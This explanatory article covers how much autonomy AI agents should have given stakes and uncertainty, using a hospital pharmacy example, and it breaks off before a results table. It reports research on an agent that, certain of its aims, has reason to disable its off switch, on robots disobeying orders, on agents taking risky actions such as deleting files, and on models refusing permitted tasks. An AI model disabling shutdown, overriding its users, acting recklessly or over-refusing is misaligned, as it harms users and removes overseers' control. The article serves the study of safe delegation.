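# Calibrating the autonomy of AI agents to risk and uncertainty

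## What it means to fit an agent's autonomy to risk and uncertainty

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf, such as by sending emails, placing orders, editing files or running code. Calibrating an agent's autonomy means deciding when it may act alone and when it should involve a person, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how well the situation is understood. Letting an agent do everything alone risks mistakes that nobody catches in time, but requiring approval for every step removes most of the reason for having one.

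Suppose a hospital pharmacy puts an agent in charge of its stock. The agent reads stock counts and usage records, places orders with suppliers and files the paperwork. Mistakes in some of these tasks would waste a few minutes, while mistakes in others could injure a patient. Much of the work repeats what the pharmacy has done thousands of times, but occasionally something comes up that has no precedent in its records.

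### Agents, autonomy and capability

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions rather than choosing a definition. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals by breaking them into steps, change its surroundings through software tools, and cope with loosely specified instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. The broader definition suits questions about autonomy better, because the index's first condition already requires a fair amount of it. A system that had to clear every action with its user might not qualify for the index, but such systems are also worth discussing.

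Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to act without a person's involvement. This definition is lightly adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. Autonomy in this sense does not imply free will. Staufer and colleagues likewise mean only automation without a human in the loop, and they treat verbs such as "choose" as shorthand for computation when they apply them to an agent.

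Capability, or how well an agent performs its tasks, is distinct from autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. An agent with excellent test scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. In the pharmacy, the same model with the same access to the ordering system could either place orders itself or draft them for a pharmacist to sign. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, however capable the underlying model is.

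Products on the market suggest that capability alone does not set an agent's autonomy. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on one of three families of models, yet their autonomy differs widely. The AI Agent Index (2025) website places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5 on a scale by Feng and colleagues, whose five levels describe the user's role, from operator to observer. Differences between three model families could hardly produce that spread by themselves. Anthropic reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone set autonomy. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The durations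 are not enough to support that conclusion, since harder tasks lengthen a stretch of work and faster models shorten it, but they do suggest that something besides capability was changing.

Even a capable agent may need limits on its autonomy, because its rare errors may do serious harm despite good average performance. Feng and colleagues recommend the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work partly for this reason, and partly because it is hard to say who is accountable when no person took part. People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. For example, a pharmacist might let an AI do the typing but still insist on choosing the drug.

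### Four responses and two errors

An agent has four options at any step. It can act, which in the pharmacy might mean placing the order. It can ask for help by referring the decision, or a question about it, to a person or a trusted system and waiting for the answer before continuing. It can abstain by taking a safe default action, such as leaving the existing order unchanged. Or it can hand the task to a person, who then makes the decision and does the work.

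Abstaining is safe only when nothing bad happens in the meantime. If the pharmacy is about to run out of a vital drug, an agent that does nothing may let it run out. An agent can also combine responses. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda on how agents should behave in unfamiliar situations, Plaut proposes that an agent ask for help and stick to a safe fallback until the help arrives, since people answer slowly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that keeps searching for the missing information while it waits for an answer, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds.

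Other researchers divide the options differently. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts an agent's proposed actions into execute, ask and refuse. It traces the scheme to two older ideas in machine learning: the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure, and "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to pass to a human. In *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents should check with their users, Pochampally (2026) separates asking for information ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). An agent can have every relevant fact and still need to ask for permission. Pochampally's list also includes refusing, for instance because an action would be harmful. Refusing differs from abstaining, in which the agent holds back because it might be wrong.

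An agent can err by acting when it should have stopped to check, or by stopping when it could have acted. Pochampally calls these errors under-intervention and over-intervention. In one of the test's examples, the agent is told to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. It can reasonably move a generated thumbnail to the trash, where the file stays recoverable for 30 days, and asking first would waste the user's time. But it should ask before permanently deleting the same thumbnail, even though the instruction is the same.

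Failing to ask does more harm the longer the job is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumed calendar quarters and the user meant fiscal ones. The harm from asking too much is less visible. *SAFETY SENTRY* notes that human-factors researchers have long warned that too many confirmation prompts cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop attending to warnings, and automation bias, in which they accept whatever the machine proposes. Needless questions therefore make people less likely to consider the necessary ones carefully. Both errors are common. The models in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* ranged from asking too much in 52% of sessions to never asking.

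Whether a choice was an error is partly a matter of judgment. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios independently. They agreed unanimously on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the remaining 7. Their agreement on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a choice was an error. An agent that guesses at a substitute drug and happens to guess right should still have asked, given the information it had.

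### Stakes and uncertainty

"Risk" in ordinary speech runs together two things that an agent's designer has to keep apart. Stakes are how much harm follows if an action turns out to be wrong. Uncertainty concerns whether it will turn out to be wrong. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the technical meaning that is now standard in many disciplines, which multiplies the two:

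risk = probability of the bad event × its severity

If severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is the statistically expected number of deaths. An American study of nuclear reactor safety brought this usage into risk analysis in 1975.

Multiplying probability by severity is useful, but the product hides differences between risks. A one-in-five chance of wasting $50 and a one-in-100,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage both have an expected loss of $10, but few people would handle them the same way. Paté-Cornell, writing on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, calls expected value an insufficient definition of risk because a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does. Agents have a further reason to consider uncertainty and severity separately, since asking a pharmacist can reduce an agent's uncertainty about which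 drug is right without making the wrong drug any less dangerous.

The highest stakes involve irreparable harm, which later good conduct cannot undo or make up for. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot reverse. The difference matters when reading figures on what agents do. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an apology can often repair a mistaken email. Claude also scored "risk" from 1 to 10 by how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong, which measures stakes, and scored autonomy on a separate scale.

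Different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Before someone tosses a coin, the uncertainty is pure chance, and no amount of information about ordinary coins would let anyone predict heads with better than even odds. Once the coin has landed under the person's hand, the odds are still even for anyone watching, but lifting the hand would reveal the answer. The watcher's uncertainty is now epistemic, which means that it comes from lack of knowledge and more information could reduce it. Asking for help is most clearly useful when uncertainty is epistemic, provided the person asked knows more than the agent or can find out. Plaut would have agents hand over risky decisions even when the uncertainty is pure chance. The supervisor cannot predict the coin any better, but can decide whether the gamble is worth taking.

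The watcher can assign a reliable probability to the hidden coin, but sometimes no reliable probability is available. An insurer can price fire cover for an ordinary house from the records of thousands of similar houses. The first hotel in orbit would have no such records, so any probability of fire would be little more than a guess. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. It makes the formula above hard to apply, because the formula needs a probability to multiply.

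A common source of uncertainty for AI systems is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Plaut cites a 2018 study in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the first. A situation unlike those in the training data is "out of distribution", or unfamiliar.

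Unfamiliarity and uncertainty often go together, and Plaut uses uncertainty as a practical stand-in for distribution shift, partly because most developers of language models do not publish their training data. But a coin toss is familiar and still uncertain, and a system can be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity also does not explain every failure. As Plaut acknowledges, some faults were already present in training, and the developers either missed or tolerated them.

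### Four tasks in the pharmacy

Stakes and familiarity can vary independently, which gives the pharmacy's agent four sorts of task.

| Task | Stakes | Situation | What a mistake would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder saline, with plenty in reserve | Low | Familiar | Leave a shelf too full or too empty until the next order |
| Sort stock records that arrive in a new file format | Low | Unfamiliar | Put records in the wrong folders, with the originals intact |
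| Refill insulin | High | Familiar | Leave patients without insulin, or supply the wrong strength |
| Pick a substitute in the first shortage of a drug | High | Unfamiliar | Give patients a drug that harms them or fails to work |

Saline and the shortage are the easy cases. Almost everyone would let the agent order saline without approving each order, but would want a person involved in choosing a substitute drug, because there is no earlier shortage to go by and patients' other medicines might interact with the new one.

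The remaining two cases show why neither measure is enough alone. If an agent considered only uncertainty, it would interrupt a pharmacist about the file format, where a mistake would at worst mean an hour of re-sorting, and send every insulin order unchecked. An agent that considered only stakes would not ask about the files, but it would stop for approval at every weekly insulin refill until the pharmacist approved them without reading. A sensible rule has to use both. For example, it could set an asking threshold, the probability of error above which the agent should ask, and make it lower where the stakes are higher.

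### Levels of automation before AI agents

The question is older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how to divide work between a human operator and a remotely controlled underwater vehicle. Divers were working at depths that put their lives at serious risk, and no robot of the time could handle one-off tasks alone. The solution was supervisory control, in which the computer ran the vehicle's arm for short periods under restricted conditions while a person watched and could take over. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. In the version usually reprinted later, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.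 The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, also includes a table of graded levels.

A single ladder gives a whole job one level of automation, though, and most jobs have parts that need different levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which could have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer would choose each level by first considering how automation affects the people involved, including their workload and their understanding of the situation, and then how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. In the drug shortage, the agent could check suppliers' stock and compare the alternatives by itself, leave the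 choice of drug to a pharmacist, and place the order once the pharmacist has chosen.

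## When acting alone is better than asking

An agent should ask when asking is likely to prevent more harm than it costs in time and delay. Four quantities turn this into an asking threshold:

- p, the probability that the action the agent is about to take is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- c, the cost of asking, including the person's time and any harm from the delay
- e, the share of wrong actions that the person checking fails to catch

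If the agent acts alone, it loses L with probability p, so acting costs pL on average. If it asks, it pays c whatever the answer turns out to be. The checker stops most wrong actions but misses a share e of them, which leaves an average loss of epL. Asking is therefore cheaper when

pL > c + epL

Moving epL to the left and dividing by L(1 − e) gives

p > c / (L(1 − e))

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. It falls as the stakes rise, and it rises with the cost of asking and with the share of errors the checker misses. A checker who misses half of all errors doubles the threshold compared with one who catches them all. If c is larger than L(1 − e), as when asking takes $5 of a pharmacist's time and a wrong decision would waste $3, the threshold is above 100% and the agent should not ask, however likely it is to be wrong.

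In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for agents built on language models, assuming that the human is always right (e = 0). They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate and the costs are known and fixed.

In practice, c and e are seldom fixed. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who have a queue of other work, so c includes the delay that a question causes for every task behind it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up, so e depends on how often the agent asks. Both effects raise the threshold for asking when the reviewer is busy. If a designer measures c and e when reviewers have little work, the agent will ask too often once the queue grows.

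### The pharmacy's figures

Suppose each question costs the pharmacy $5, mostly in the pharmacist's time, and the pharmacist catches every error. The asking threshold is then $5 divided by L. Suppose also that the agent can only narrow its probability of error to between 0.01% and 2%.

| Loss if wrong | Asking threshold | Average loss from acting alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 1 cent to $2 | Act |
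| $1,000 | 0.5% | 10 cents to $20 | Depends on where p lies |
| $100,000 | 0.005% | $10 to $2,000 | Ask |

The top of the range is 200 times the bottom, yet two of the three decisions are the same anywhere in it. With $100 at stake, even a 2% chance of error is below the threshold. With $100,000 at stake, even a 0.01% chance is above it. A better estimate of p would be useful only in the middle case. For most of its decisions, an agent therefore needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold.

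### Refusals and fresh mistakes

The formula counts only one kind of mistake by the checker, which is letting a wrong action through. A pharmacist can also refuse an order that was right. If this happens to a share f of good orders, and each refusal costs G, then asking costs a further (1 − p)fG and the threshold becomes

(c + fG) / (L(1 − e) + fG)

If the pharmacist in the earlier $100,000 decision wrongly refuses 2% of good orders, and each wrong refusal costs $5,000 because a patient goes without a drug, the threshold rises from 0.005% to about 0.1%. An agent with a 0.05% chance of error should then act alone, although it should ask under the simpler formula.

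Experiments also show that people can lose accuracy by wrongly overruling an AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles along with the predictions of an AI that was right 60% of the time. The best-performing group, which also saw the AI's probabilities for each option, scored 60.5%. The researchers calculated that this group would have scored 69.5% under a policy that used the AI's answer whenever the probability of its top option was far enough above that of the runner-up, and the person's answer otherwise. The policy corrected fewer of the AI's errors than the people did (31% against 38%), but it kept more of the AI's correct answers (95% against 76%). The calculation reused the answers of 20 participants, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

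A helper who starts from scratch can make errors that the agent would not have made. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small AI model that can hand its task to a stronger one, which then produces its own answer. In this analysis, the agent should hand over the task when p exceeds the helper's error rate plus c/L. This threshold never falls below the helper's error rate, however high the stakes are. If a pharmacist who chooses a drug afresh is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold for the $100,000 decision is 1.005%, about 200 times the threshold for a pharmacist who reviews the agent's choice and catches every error. The threshold can therefore depend heavily on whether the agent asks for a review of its choice or for a new answer.

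### When the probability is itself uncertain

That leaves the $1,000 order, where the possible values of p lie on both sides of the threshold. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about average cost, should treat an estimate of p based on a guess the same as one based on ten thousand past orders. The loss from acting is proportional to p, so the average loss is the average value of p times $1,000. If the agent's average estimate is 1%, acting costs $10 on average and it should ask, but if the estimate is 0.3%, acting costs $3 on average and it should go ahead.

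This argument requires a reliable average, which can't be worked out from a range alone. Halfway between 0.01% and 2% is about 1%, a risk at which the agent should ask. But someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might put the middle at about 0.14%, which is low enough for the agent to act alone.

The argument also assumes that the agent cannot learn anything more before it decides, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, depending on whether the supplier has changed its product codes. An agent that cannot find out which should ask, at a cost of $5. If it can look up the codes, it will act when p is 0.01%, at an average loss of 10 cents, and ask when p is 2%. The average cost falls to $2.55, so the lookup is worth up to $2.45. The lookup would be worth nothing if p were known to be 1.005%, the average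 of the two values.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information: the expected result of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected result of the best decision now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an agent should question its user. The agent lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, updates the probabilities and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks the best question if the gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed level. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned level in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point, with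 medical diagnosis, worth 10. The value-of-information method asks more readily when a correct answer is worth more, whereas a fixed confidence level treats the two tasks alike.

Information has no value if it cannot change the decision, even when it concerns something important. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy maker choosing the most profitable blend. At today's true price of glucose syrup, the highest achievable profit is $2,800 instead of $3,250, but the best blend stays the same, so an agent planning the blend loses nothing by not asking about that price. The price of maltose does change the best blend. In the paper's tests on 43 planning tasks, four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered to the plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not, so their questions were only a little better targeted than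 questions asked without regard to the decision.

The value of information can also be a reason to delay a question. In Shaikh's model, each step of work gives the agent more evidence about whether it will succeed. The agent should therefore sometimes continue for a while, even when handing over at once would be better than committing to finish the job alone.

A wide range for p also suggests that the average may be wrong, especially in a situation the agent has not met before. If an agent estimates p at 0.3% for the $1,000 order but the true figure is 2%, acting costs $20 on average, $15 more than asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. Shaikh proves a related bound and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than improving the decision rule.

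An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supports that conclusion. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on worked examples of the cost comparison, each with a figure for how accurate predictions were in cases of that kind. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test, even in a domain left out of its training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model chose correctly about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure that was usually too high. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise found that calibrated probabilities, which match how often things happen, are key to getting agents to weigh cost against uncertainty well.

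Finally, a designer might refuse to average over the possible values of p because no weighting of them is trustworthy, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. One rule for deciding without an average is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. If $300 is at stake, acting has an expected cost of up to $6 and asking always costs $5, so the agent should ask. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the choice that would have been best had p been known, and picks the one with the smallest possible shortfall. Here the agent should act, because acting would waste at most $1, if p is really 2%, while asking could waste $4.97, if p is really 0.01%. Tang and colleagues use minimax regret to measure the value of each missing fact without assigning it a probability. The choice between such rules depends partly on how much risk the people affected are willing to bear.

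### From the reject option to learning to defer

The asking threshold is older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The usual modern statement of the rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and c to a rejection. The system should reject an input when its most likely class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the asking threshold with L = 1 and e = 0.

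*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The system should answer "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 80%, answer "negative" if it is below 20%, and reject anything in between. It should answer "positive" at either 88% or 96%, so it doesn't need to know which is right, just as the pharmacy's agent needed only a rough idea of p for two of its three decisions. Chow also described the trade-off designers face, since a system can make fewer errors by rejecting more inputs. But the rule does not account for who handles the rejected inputs, or how well.

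Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied expected costs and benefits to software that acts on a user's behalf. Its example was LookOut, a program that read the email on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when the user does not. The values in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Horvitz describes.

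| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these values, the best choice is to do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 33%, to ask if it is between 33% and 75%, and to fill in the appointment if it is above 75%. Horvitz added a second threshold, between asking and doing nothing, and took into account the harm of failing to help. The thresholds could also change with circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so the program should be more certain before it acts, but a user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

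Neither approach took account of the person's own weaknesses. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the model passes the person the cases they are likely to handle better. In the paper's example, a model screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognizing the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more of the cases the doctor knows well, including some where it is fairly confident.

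Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the older rule when the person's expected loss is the same in every case. They let the e in the asking threshold vary from case to case. In their experiments, which used partly simulated decision makers, deferring this way made the whole system more accurate or fairer, even when the person was inconsistent or biased. The pharmacy's agent might likewise ask a pharmacist about drug interactions but not about whether a supplier's invoice adds up.

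### The off-switch game

So far, the designer has chosen the rule and the agent has followed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered whether an agent choosing for itself would have reason to defer, and in particular whether it would let a person switch it off. They modelled the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It can take the action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

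Suppose the human is rational and knows U. The human will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. In symbols, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and acting is worth E[U]. If the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that U is +10 and a 10% chance that it is −50, then:

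acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better by 5, which is the 10% chance of error times the loss of 50 that the human would prevent. This game has no penalty for waiting, but if the penalty were more than 5, the robot would do better to act, as the asking threshold also implies.

Deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting, because max(U, 0) is never less than U, the action's value to the human. Deferring is strictly better than either acting or switching itself off whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of U. A robot that is sure U equals 4 expects to gain nothing by waiting,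 and if it thinks the human might switch it off by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

However, a robot's uncertainty has to match the evidence. In simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

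### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability r, whichever way U turns out. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × (−50) × r = 9 − 14r

If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7.6, still more than the 4 from acting. The two are equal when the error rate is about 36%. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2.

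In this game, deferring to a person is worse than acting alone only if the person stops good actions. Someone who approves everything lets every bad action through, but deferring to them is still worth 4, the same as acting alone. Outside the game, asking takes time and effort, so asking someone who approves everything is a waste.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which human errors do less harm, because people err mostly when little is at stake. They found that the robot's incentive to defer to the human grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less rational. As an example of when not to defer, they describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler could hardly judge whether something was wrong.

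Later work extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

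*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant. A robot that knows something the human does not may then serve the human better by acting without waiting, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the pharmacy's agent might have read a recall notice that the pharmacist has not seen. In this version, the robot always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one. The paper also shows that simple ways of giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to defer.

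One objection to obedience is that it gives up some value when people give wrong orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The robot does not know the person's preferences, but it can learn about them from the orders. Milli and colleagues call the extra value it produces, compared with following every order, its "autonomy advantage". They prove that an ideal robot, which combines all the evidence from past orders correctly, never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, because many orders together can reveal what the person wants even when some of them are mistakes. In the long run the advantage is largest for people who err most, although their orders also take longer to learn from.

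But the proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the person. These robots disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Suppose the pharmacist keeps ordering from the more expensive of two suppliers because the cheaper one's labels are easy to misread. An agent that considers only price and delivery time would take these orders for mistakes and switch them to the cheaper supplier. Robots whose models included irrelevant features did much less harm. They were more obedient than necessary, but still ended up doing better than fully obedient ones.

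Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and uses them to check its model of the person. With a sound model, a robot of the kind they simulated should almost always agree with the first order a person gives. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features and did not reduce the performance of the others in the end. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible advice for current agents because nobody has a complete list of what people care about, and an agent's model of a person is much more likely to leave something out than to include too much.

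## Grading the harm an action could do, and how cautious to be about it

The asking threshold depends on L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. An agent rarely has a dollar figure for L, so designers usually sort actions into grades of harm, from none to severe.

### Features of harm

Suppose the pharmacy's agent switches a drug to a different supplier. The harm a mistaken switch could do depends on at least five features.

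| Feature | Lower grade | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The drug is a vitamin tablet | The drug is a blood thinner, and the wrong strength can cause bleeding |
| Reversibility | The supplier accepts cancellations until the evening | The order ships at once and the supplier takes no returns |
| Reach | One ward uses the drug | Every hospital in the group copies the switch |
| Time until someone notices | A pharmacist checks each delivery | The tablets go straight into an automatic dispenser |
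| Consent | A mistake costs money to the pharmacy, which chose to use the agent | A mistake harms patients, who never agreed to the risk |

Some of these features multiply. If the wrong product does $10 of harm per patient per day, 20 patients take it and a pharmacist notices after two days, then L is $400. If a question costs $5, the asking threshold is 1.25%. If 200 patients take it for 30 days, L is $60,000 and the threshold is about 0.008%. That is 150 times lower, although the drug and the daily harm to each patient are the same.

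Reversibility limits the loss. If the pharmacy can spend $50 to undo a mistaken order before anyone takes a tablet, L is about $50, however dangerous the drug is. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, so an action that is reversible in principle may deserve a high grade if errors tend to stay hidden. Consent affects who may accept the risk but not the size of the loss, since a manager can risk the pharmacy's budget more freely than a patient's health.

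Researchers have drawn up similar lists. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, uses six features. Four roughly match severity, reversibility, reach and the chance of catching an error, although the last concerns catching it before the action takes effect. The other two are how vulnerable the affected person or thing is, and how many other people or systems depend on it. A mistake in a company-wide email template, for example, does more harm than one in a personal draft. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds privilege, meaning whether an action gives someone lasting access. Giving a new supplier a login to the ordering system, for example, may not harm anyone immediately, but it makes later harm easier.

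### Grading by domain and grading by action

The simplest way to grade harm is by domain, with medicine and finance rated high and office work rated low. This is easy to apply, and it reflects that mistakes in medicine tend to fall on vulnerable people. But within medicine, it gives reading a stock count the same grade as choosing a substitute drug. Within finance, by contrast, *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns different severity weights to different actions, from 0.5 for querying internal data to 5.0 for executing trades, making credit decisions and wiring money. A domain label can also set the grade too low. Deleting a calendar entry would be rated low as office work, even if the entry were for a patient's operation.

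Grading each action avoids these mistakes if the grade accounts for the action's details. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades a tool call together with its settings, because deleting the records that match a filter is much safer than running the same command without the filter. In the pharmacy, the same tool can order 10 boxes or 10,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes, however, that while coarse grades block safe actions, very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain. The paper describes a compromise in which fixed rules block some actions and approve others, and a person decides the rest.

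Even accurate grades for single actions miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the agent cuts the weekly order of a drug by another 2% each week to reduce waste. Each cut is small and easy to reverse, but after 30 weeks the order is 45% smaller. The scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its top grade for a series of actions that grow more severe with each step, such as copying data out of a system and then deleting it. The 30 cuts would not qualify because they are equally severe.

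It is better to measure the total change directly than to add up the grades. If the pharmacy's agent had to ask before moving an order more than 10% from the level a pharmacist last approved, it would have to stop at the sixth cut. *Recursive Governance* warns against scoring an agent by summing the weights of all its tools. An agent with 40 read-only tools would then score 20, four times as much as an agent whose only tool wires money.

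### How well language models grade harm

A language model may recognise that an action is dangerous and take it anyway. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. Another language model simulated the tools, so the agents could do no real damage.

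Each model took three tests on each situation. In the first, the model read a short, abstract description and said whether the action was risky. In the second, it answered the same question about the full record of what the agent had done. In the third, it received the record up to just before the risky action and had to continue the task. The models passed the first test at least 98% of the time and the second 78% of the time on average, but the third only 13% of the time. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was not consistently smaller for more capable models.

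The design probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed the third test only if it received the highest safety score. Still, the models clearly had knowledge they were not using. When the researchers added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the third test rose from 18% to 55%. It reached 80% when the same model also reviewed each proposed action using an abstract description of the situation.

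Those models are now old, but newer ones have a milder form of the same problem. Shang and colleagues asked 20 models for their next step in 1,249 situations. The most capable models acted unsafely 5–7% of the time when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, but 27–40% of the time when there was none and they should have stopped, checked or suggested something else. Most of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse, at 58–83%. Models whose reasoning identified the risk generally acted more safely, but not always. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, has a separate category for agents that notice a risk and go ahead anyway.

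The figures from *AURA-Eval* are approximate, because a panel of language models judged what was safe. When people checked the method, a slightly larger panel agreed with them on 79% of those judgments. The test also covers only the next decision, so it would not detect harm like the shrinking orders.

Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse permitted actions that look dangerous. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, wrote 1,000 sets of four tasks. The tasks in each set share the same tools and much the same workflow, but differ in how risky they look and whether they are allowed. A pharmacy version might consist of:

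- an ordinary order for saline
- a large morphine order, described in alarming terms, that the hospital has approved for a new cancer ward
- a routine-looking change of address that sends morphine to someone with no right to it
- an open request to steal morphine

The second and third tasks are the hard ones, because appearances point the wrong way. These are the results for five of the 17 systems that Yang and colleagues tested:

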